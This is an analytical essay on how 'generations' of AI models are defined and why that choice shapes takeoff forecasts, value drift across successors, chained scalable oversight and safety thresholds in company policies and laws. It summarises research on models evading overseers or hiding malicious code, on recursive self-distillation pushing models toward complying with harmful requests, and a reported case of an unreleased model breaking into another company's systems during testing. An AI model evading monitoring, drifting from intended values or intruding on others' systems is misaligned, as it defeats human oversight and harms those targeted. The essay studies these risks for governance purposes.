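The constant makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. c reaches infinity after about 11 years if R is 0.1, and in less than five if R is 1. Solomonoff points out that an infinity like this usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and instead forecasts growth of at least 100-fold within the 11 years. That forecast still depends on the least trustworthy part of the curve, because in the equations c reaches 10 about 14 months before the infinity and 100 only six weeks before it.

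The version with separate steps comes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the machines experience time. Once machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, likewise expected more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Yudkowsky's series does need a unit, the doubling of speed, because it sets the length of each interval. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument, and Chalmers notes that physics would end the series well before infinity.)

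If each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, then

total time = first interval ÷ (1 − ratio)

If the first interval is 12 months and each later interval is half the one before, the total cannot exceed 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months, however many generations follow. Another forecaster might count every two of these generations as one. The first interval is then 12 + 6 = 18 months and the next is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 months, so the ratio is one quarter and the limit is 18 ÷ (1 − ¼), again 24 months. After 22.5 months, the first forecaster has counted four generations and the second has counted two, but both expect the series to end at 24 months.

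The two forecasts agree only if each keeps its own interval and ratio. Combining the 18-month interval from one with the ratio of a half from the other gives 36 months, and the opposite mistake gives 16. "Each generation will take half as long as the last" is therefore a forecast only if it comes with a definition of a generation.

Grouping also works only when every group contains the same number of steps, and a change of criterion usually produces unequal groups. In *AI 2027*, the intervals between capability tiers shrink while weight updates still come once a day, so no fixed number of updates makes up a tier.

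Ord's argument implies that there is no end date if the steps have a minimum length. In the 12-month example, the fifth interval is 23 days and the tenth is 17 hours, which is far too short for a large pretraining run. If no step can take less than a month, the intervals are 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 and so on. Relabelling is still harmless, as long as the forecaster who counts in pairs also doubles the minimum.

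If the intervals stop shrinking, there is also no end date. Interconnects cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", his argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. A strong enough brake raises the ratio to 1 or more, much as low returns to research do in Davidson's growth model.

### Errors passed down the chain

Good made his claim about the last invention on the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but Chalmers leaves it out. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so every successor would have to be docile too. Chalmers is fairly hopeful about this. He says that if people create AI that values scientific progress, it will be natural for that AI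 to create successors that value it too.

A common worry is that even excellent copying fails if the chain is long enough. If each generation keeps 99% of the intended values, 0.99ⁿ of them remain after n generations. In the earlier examples, n for one year of fast progress is 3 if we count back-to-back pretraining runs, 9 if we count fourfold jumps in effective compute, and 365 if we count daily updates.

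| Generations in the year | Values kept at 99% per generation | Rate per generation if the year keeps 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pretraining runs | 97% | 99% |
| 9 fourfold jumps | 91% | 99.67% |
| 365 daily updates | 2.6% | 99.992% |

The middle column applies the same 99% to steps of very different sizes, so it can't show that frequent updating is disastrous. An overnight update is a much smaller step than a new base model, and the same company with the same models can't end the year with both 97% and 2.6% of the intended values. The last column corrects for this by taking the kth root of the rate when the step is k times smaller. If 99% is instead the daily rate, a four-month generation keeps only 29%.

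Drift depends on the number of steps only if the steps themselves introduce errors, which could plausibly happen in a few ways. The old model may describe its values badly when it writes the instructions or training data for the new one. A network that starts from random weights has to relearn every value, whereas an updated network starts with the values it already has. A new overseer may also apply the old standards differently.

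A better formula separates these events from drift that builds up during training:

values kept = (share kept per handover)ⁿ × (share kept per year of training)ᵗ

Here n is the number of handovers and t is the time in years. Suppose each handover keeps 99% and each year of training keeps 95%. After one year, a company with nine handovers keeps 87%, one with three keeps 92%, and one that updates a single model every day without a handover keeps 95%. Daily updating, which came last in the table, now comes first. These figures are invented, but daily updating without handovers does best whenever handovers do damage and small updates add nothing beyond the ordinary drift of training.

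The race ending of *AI 2027* includes both kinds of risk. Agent-4 drifts gradually without any handover, and then a handover occurs when it designs Agent-5. By that time, even a perfectly faithful copy of Agent-4 would be a bad outcome.

Experiments give little support to a constant rate of loss. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained two open models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests, which the original models had refused or answered safely. In each round, the current model acted as a teacher that saw the request with a short added cue, such as "Excellent". The student learned to respond in the same way without the cue, then became the next teacher. On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 26% to as much as 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3.

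The effect depended on the cue. When it was "Do not help with my request", the same procedure left misalignment roughly unchanged or reduced it. In early trials, randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause misalignment either, though some carefully selected ones did. So a long chain of updates can do great damage, but the number of updates doesn't predict how much. The high figures come from the stage of training with the worst combined scores on two safety tests, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

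Like gradual changes in behaviour, slow drift in values shows up only when a model is compared with a fixed starting point. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring recursive self-improvement, therefore measures every version against the initial model. The total drift it measures is the same whether the process is counted as 100 generations or one.

### Small steps against many steps

Writers who expect AI to align its successors often deliberately assume small steps between generations. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that no system needs to align one vastly smarter than itself, because "each generation of AI" only has to align a slightly more capable successor. The argument assumes the capability criterion. In its example, AI agents that are trustworthy on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months build agents that are trustworthy on 24-month tasks.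 Many of the weaker agents could together check one stronger agent, or test it on questions whose answers they have and it does not.

One commenter asks how anyone would know whether a change had improved the successor or just helped it evade oversight. The reply is that a slightly weaker AI checks the successor, an even weaker one checked that AI, and so on back to the first system, which people have to align themselves. This argument has the same form as Chalmers's third premise. It works if every step succeeds, but keeping each AI only slightly weaker than the next requires more steps, and each one could fail.

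Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. A trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, with Elo ratings for both. The whole chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every game, so its probability is the product of the separate ones. Unlike the 99% in the table above, the probability for each game changes with the size of the step:

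chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's lead in rating points at that game.

For example, suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 99% of the time, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides, and the final model is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Steps | Gap per step | Chance of success per step | Chance for the whole chain |
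|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 points | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 400 points | 91% | 75% |
| 9 | 133 points | 97.9% | 83% |
| 365 | 3.3 points | 99.0% | 2.5% |

Dividing the gap into more steps helps a great deal at first, but in this example, going beyond seven steps does harm. An overseer has a 1% chance of losing even to its equal, so every handover of trust carries at least that risk, however small the gain in ability, and the number of handovers matters. A company that updates daily but hands over oversight only seven times a year belongs near the third row, not in the last.

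The real chances of success may be much lower. For a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time, and about 10% of the time when a model hides malicious code. The games were simple, and the experimenters told models to cheat. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although an overseer that misses a flaw once may well miss it again.

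They also give a formula for repeated risks. If each instance carries a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 instances. That takes 23 years with three instances a year, but 69 days with one a day. Again, both figures can describe the same company only if a daily update is as dangerous as a four-month project. The probability and interval used in the formula must refer to the same kind of event.

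Errors might also shrink along the chain. If the chance of failure is 1% at the first step and a tenth as large at each step after that, the total never rises above about 1.1%, even for an infinite chain. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for case like this, a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems that start out aligned and wise enough would improve both qualities in their successors. Their willingness to accept human correction would also pass through "AI generations" and become more robust. It is uncertain whether such a basin exists and how hard it is to enter.

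Redwood Research doesn't say what separates one of these generations from the next. The discussion suggests more capable successor systems, so the capability criterion is the closest fit. But its main estimates don't require a definition of a generation, because they measure the extra safety work, relative to capabilities work, or the lead time over outside threats needed to stay in the basin. Its author thinks that, with a good start, AI systems would probably manage with a small or moderate lead, such as a month. The length of that lead doesn't depend on how many successors the AI systems build during it.

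### Time for review

Dividing a year by the number of generations gives an average interval of 122 days with three generations, 41 with nine and one with 365. This interval equals the time available for each check only if every generation needs one full check and reviewers do the checks one after another.

If a full review takes 30 days, three take 90 days and nine take 270, which just fits into a year. Reviewing 365 updates the same way would take 30 years. A company might instead do a full review after each of three new pretraining runs and a one-hour automatic test after each daily update. That comes to about 105 days of testing, most of which could overlap with other work. Because each of these 368 checks takes either one hour or 30 days, their average length is of no use in planning them.

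The light tests are adequate only if small updates can't do serious harm between full reviews, and the self-distillation results give reason to doubt that. Interconnects expects companies to start training models while they are in use, and warns that such a model "doesn't have time for the usual safety training". It also notes that developers may merge several checkpoints during post-training. A merged model has more than one parent, so a reviewer can't simply carry over the last approval in the line. If one parent is three updates from the last full review and the other is ten, the merged model is the fourth generation since that review counting through the first parent and the eleventh counting through the second.

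*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that even in a single line of successors, certifying each stage never certifies that alignment will persist. No general procedure can decide in advance, for every possible self-modification, whether it will preserve alignment, and a check after the change leaves a period in which the new system is already acting. This rules out a universal guarantee, but it is still possible to get useful evidence about a particular model. A company can also eliminate the dangerous period by keeping the new weights out of use until the check is finished, as a waiting period like Amodei's would require, but this adds the full length of the check to the interval for each generation that has to wait.

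## Company thresholds and laws that depend on the definition

A poor definition of a generation makes a forecast less useful, but in a company policy or a regulation it may produce a safety rule that never applies, or one that applies every few hours. Few of the rules below use the word "generation", but each requires someone to decide when a model counts as a new one, or how much better a new model must be before the rule applies.

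### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. A model reaches that level if it meets the capability tier of a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of such an improvement, and four weeks as an example of the shorter time.

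Four weeks implies a baseline of 20 weeks, or 140 days. The actual dates give several other baselines, because OpenAI made each model public in two stages.

| From | To | Baseline | One fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 announcement, 20 December 2024 | 99 days | 20 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 release, 16 April 2025 | 216 days | 43 days |
| Full o1 release, 5 December 2024 | o3 announcement, 20 December 2024 | 15 days | 3 days |
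| Full o1 release, 5 December 2024 | o3 release, 16 April 2025 | 132 days | 26 days |

The last row is closest to OpenAI's four weeks, so the company probably had the two full releases in mind. But 106 of the 132 days between those releases fell in 2025, so that interval is an odd measure of progress in 2024. The first row uses the interval between the models' first public appearances, both of which were in 2024. A company that produced an equivalent improvement every 25 days would meet the threshold under the last row but not under the first.

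The dates matter less than what counts as equivalent. By the pretraining criterion, OpenAI's example probably isn't a new generation, since o1 and o3 seem to share a base model. If "generational" meant a new base model, the threshold would be almost impossible to reach, because OpenAI would need to pretrain one about every four weeks and its shortest known interval is 133 days. If any weight update counted, Cursor would meet the threshold several times a day.

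It is more sensible to read the threshold as a rate of gain on a capability scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists scores on an internal Anthropic index that combines many abilities, with o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149. That gain of 6.5 points in 132 days is 18 points a year, so the threshold would be five times that, or 90 points a year. If the index has roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, on which the frontier was recently gaining 15 points a year, OpenAI is far from reaching the threshold. OpenAI has not adopted this reading or any other.

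An online critique from May 2026 objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, give a way to compare two improvements, or specify how long "several months" is. The critique also argues that the threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, and the pace jumps to five times its old rate and stays there, AI makes two and a half years' worth of progress (the critique rounds this to three) before OpenAI has to stop. The pace would probably keep rising, too. If it were 5, 10 and then 20 times the old rate for two months each, AI would make almost six years' worth of progress.

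The critique adds that measurement error might hide a fivefold speedup. It cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, which gives a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That range is only about threefold, so it wouldn't hide a fivefold change by itself. Later data gave a wider range for the same estimate, 1.5× to 64× a year. That range could easily hide a fivefold change, because its top is about ten times as fast as its bottom on a logarithmic scale.

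The other route to Critical, an AI that already outdoes the best human researchers, doesn't help much according to the critique, because the warning comes too late and OpenAI names no test for it. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them. The conditions for this include a public acknowledgement and an internal assessment that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

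The critique's proposed replacement is for companies to halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts. The critique's forecast, based on a doubling every 3.5 months, was that the time horizon would reach two months in about two years.

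This rule is clearer, but it also needs to specify whether the two months are working time or calendar time. Two months of human working time are about 340 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, reaching that would take 4.8 doublings, or 17 months. Two calendar months are 1,460 hours, which would take 6.9 doublings, or 24 months. Measurement is a bigger problem. Within weeks of the proposal, METR found that its hardest tasks could no longer put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, so a company could have crossed the threshold without anyone being able to show it.

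Some readers of the critique wanted companies to stop immediately. The reply was that this would be ideal, but a future red line is more politically acceptable.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: the coming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing. Neither reason concerns the definition of a generational improvement, and it is unclear whether the rewrite will change that wording.

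### Anthropic's fourfold and twofold triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used the effective-compute criterion. It required the company to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, even during a training run. The tests had to include fine-tuning to bring out abilities the model might not otherwise show.

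If effective compute grows by 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.2 months, so the three-month limit would nearly always come first. The fourfold trigger comes first only if growth exceeds 2.4 OOMs a year. It was in effect a provision for takeoff, when growth of 5.5 OOMs a year would require a test every 40 days.

A reader at the time worried about a model in training that had already used three times as much compute as GPT-4. This is below the fourfold threshold, so Anthropic could leave the model untested until the three months ended. Gains from better scaffolding could also go undetected between tests.

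In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of accumulated post-training and similar improvements. The new criterion covers gains that may not show up in a compute figure, but "six months' worth" becomes ambiguous once research accelerates. If post-training improves five times as fast, six calendar months contain two and a half years' worth of improvements at the old rate.

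Anthropic has also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of progress into one. The May 2026 critique contrasts this twofold speedup with OpenAI's fivefold one. Anthropic's threshold also has a better-defined baseline. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which it estimated grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000, so the threshold is about three orders of magnitude in a single year.

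The choice of baseline years matters a lot. Davidson and Houlden put recent growth at 1 OOM a year, so two years of progress would be only 2 OOMs. If Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025, as METR's index figures suggest, it is now about 2 OOMs a year. Anthropic would then be making two recent years' worth of progress in one year, but would still be an OOM short of its own threshold. If only the acceleration caused by AI should count, the relevant figure is Lifland and colleagues' 1.7, which is below two on either baseline.

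### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei's proposed speed limit, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies to individual models, so it depends on what counts as a new one. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

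This is a capability criterion, but in that passage Amodei doesn't define "significantly" or say which earlier model to compare with. If companies compare each version with the one before, they could avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps.

Anthropic's own 14-day commitment instead covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). This wording sets no minimum size for the advance, so it includes a model that advances the frontier only slightly and excludes a strong model that doesn't advance it. If the commitment had existed in July 2026, Anthropic could probably have used Claude Opus 5 for AI research immediately, because it ranked the model no higher overall than Fable 5. "The frontier" could also mean either Anthropic's best model or the industry's.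 If a competitor is well ahead, a large step for Anthropic might not advance the industry's frontier.

The 14 days start "after training", which is a problem for a model that never finishes training, like Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that deals with most of these gaps. A developer sends an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each checkpoint. For a fixed number of days afterward, the company may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90.

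The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Because each checkpoint is compared with that model rather than the previous checkpoint, a long series of small improvements eventually triggers the rule. From then on, every weight update has to wait. "Substantially" still has to be defined numerically, but a developer that wrongly claims a family isn't covered would face a penalty.

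This rule doesn't stop daily updating, because the waits can overlap. A company could file a new checkpoint every day and also put a ten-day-old one into use every day. Adding up the waits for 300 updates, which gives thousands of days, makes sense only if each update must wait for the previous one to be cleared.

Under annawang's rule, a developer may also keep training a checkpoint's own weights during the wait. Blocking this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. But the exemption allows something like Agent-2's daily loop. Although the company couldn't ask the new version to design experiments, the model might keep improving itself through practice.

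Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he is worried about once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and he considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and find that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by even less, 37 days. They find that 60-day waits would delay it by 126 days.

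Their figures are lower than the wait multiplied by the number of generations, because research continues during a wait. The company keeps working with its best approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The multiplication assumes that all research stops during each wait, and its result depends on how a generation is defined.

For earlier milestones, Lifland himself estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If the wait applied only to "significantly" better models, researchers could use smaller improvements immediately, and the delay would shrink.

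Anthropic has made a second commitment that uses the pretraining criterion. Parekh reports that it is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lifland's model predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks it slightly underestimates the delay. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks, though the two policies aren't quite comparable because the wait would recur and the pause happens once. Still, a pause in pretraining does little if researchers can keep improving algorithms and post-training existing models.

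### Limits on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, they also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They point to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of proposing no limits.

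Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

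OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the detailed case earlier in November, when he published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Such limits have an advantage over limits on training compute, because better algorithms and data lower perplexity even when compute stays the same. Tenobrus, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity much better than compute alone for that reason. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

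But perplexity depends only on the base model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity therefore does not capture anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. The figures that oaoage lists from his article show how much a model can learn that way.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
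|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The step from o1 to o3, which OpenAI used in 2025 as an example of a generational improvement, barely changes the loss that OpenAI proposed as a common measure in 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

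Pachocki had already named this weakness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists three others from his post: losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to any particular danger, and nobody knows how low they can go. Kaplan agrees that losses are hard to compare across companies. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

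Developers could also manipulate the figure. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never used the letter Z could surely still be extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text worse than its rivals, so it could stay under a limit they had reached. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan thinks such evasion would cost almost nothing.

His last objection is that companies that couldn't lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. He would track perplexity alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues similarly would welcome a perplexity limit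 as one part of a larger system, but consider it weaker than other ways to slow development.

### The European Union's guidelines

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models come closest to the pretraining criterion. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same company does to it afterwards belongs to the same model, however much training the company adds.

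Whether extra training produces a new model can depend on which company does it. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a 10^26 FLOP original, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi 2.5, and could be above or below the one-third threshold depending on how much compute it used.

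The test measures physical compute, so it misses modifications that improve a model substantially with little compute. A company that turned an ordinary language model into an early reasoning model, using a hundredth of the original's pretraining compute, might have achieved the equivalent of a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics. It would have used only a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the test's threshold.

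A series of modifications could also stay below the one-third threshold if each company compares its work only with the model it received. If nine companies in a row each add 30% more training, none of them crosses the threshold, but the final model has had more than ten times as much training as the original.

A company that continues training its own model is still subject to some of the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. OpenAI will update a model's safety report if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because post-training has materially changed what the model can do. It will also consider an update every six months.

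This adds a capability criterion to the pretraining one, with exceptions. OpenAI won't consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. During a fast takeoff, a company might always have a better model due within a month. As with Amodei's proposal, OpenAI doesn't state how large a "material" change must be. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but it hasn't promised to do so each time.

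### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model can therefore become a frontier model after its original training run. For example, if a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, even though the company has not trained a new base model and may not have renamed the existing one.

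California's threshold also measures physical compute, and it would have sorted OpenAI's models of early 2025 in the same order as a perplexity limit. GPT-4.5, at roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the threshold, while o3, at less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen below it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned about this before the law passed. He argued that most frontier AI laws assume capability gains come from larger pretraining runs, and that reasoning methods weaken that assumption.

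For models over the threshold, California also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially". A new base model clearly needs a report, and an overnight fix to one behaviour presumably doesn't, but a developer can't tell from the phrase whether to compare an update with the version just before it or with the one in its last report.

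Deployment here means making the model available to others, so a company can use a new model for its own research without publishing this report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement doesn't depend on what counts as a new model, although AI could progress a great deal in three months during a takeoff.

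The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A distilled model that inherited dangerous abilities from the original could therefore count as a frontier model even if its own training used far less compute than the threshold. A company could still distill a model for less than $5 million, and falling training costs would make that easier every year. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.
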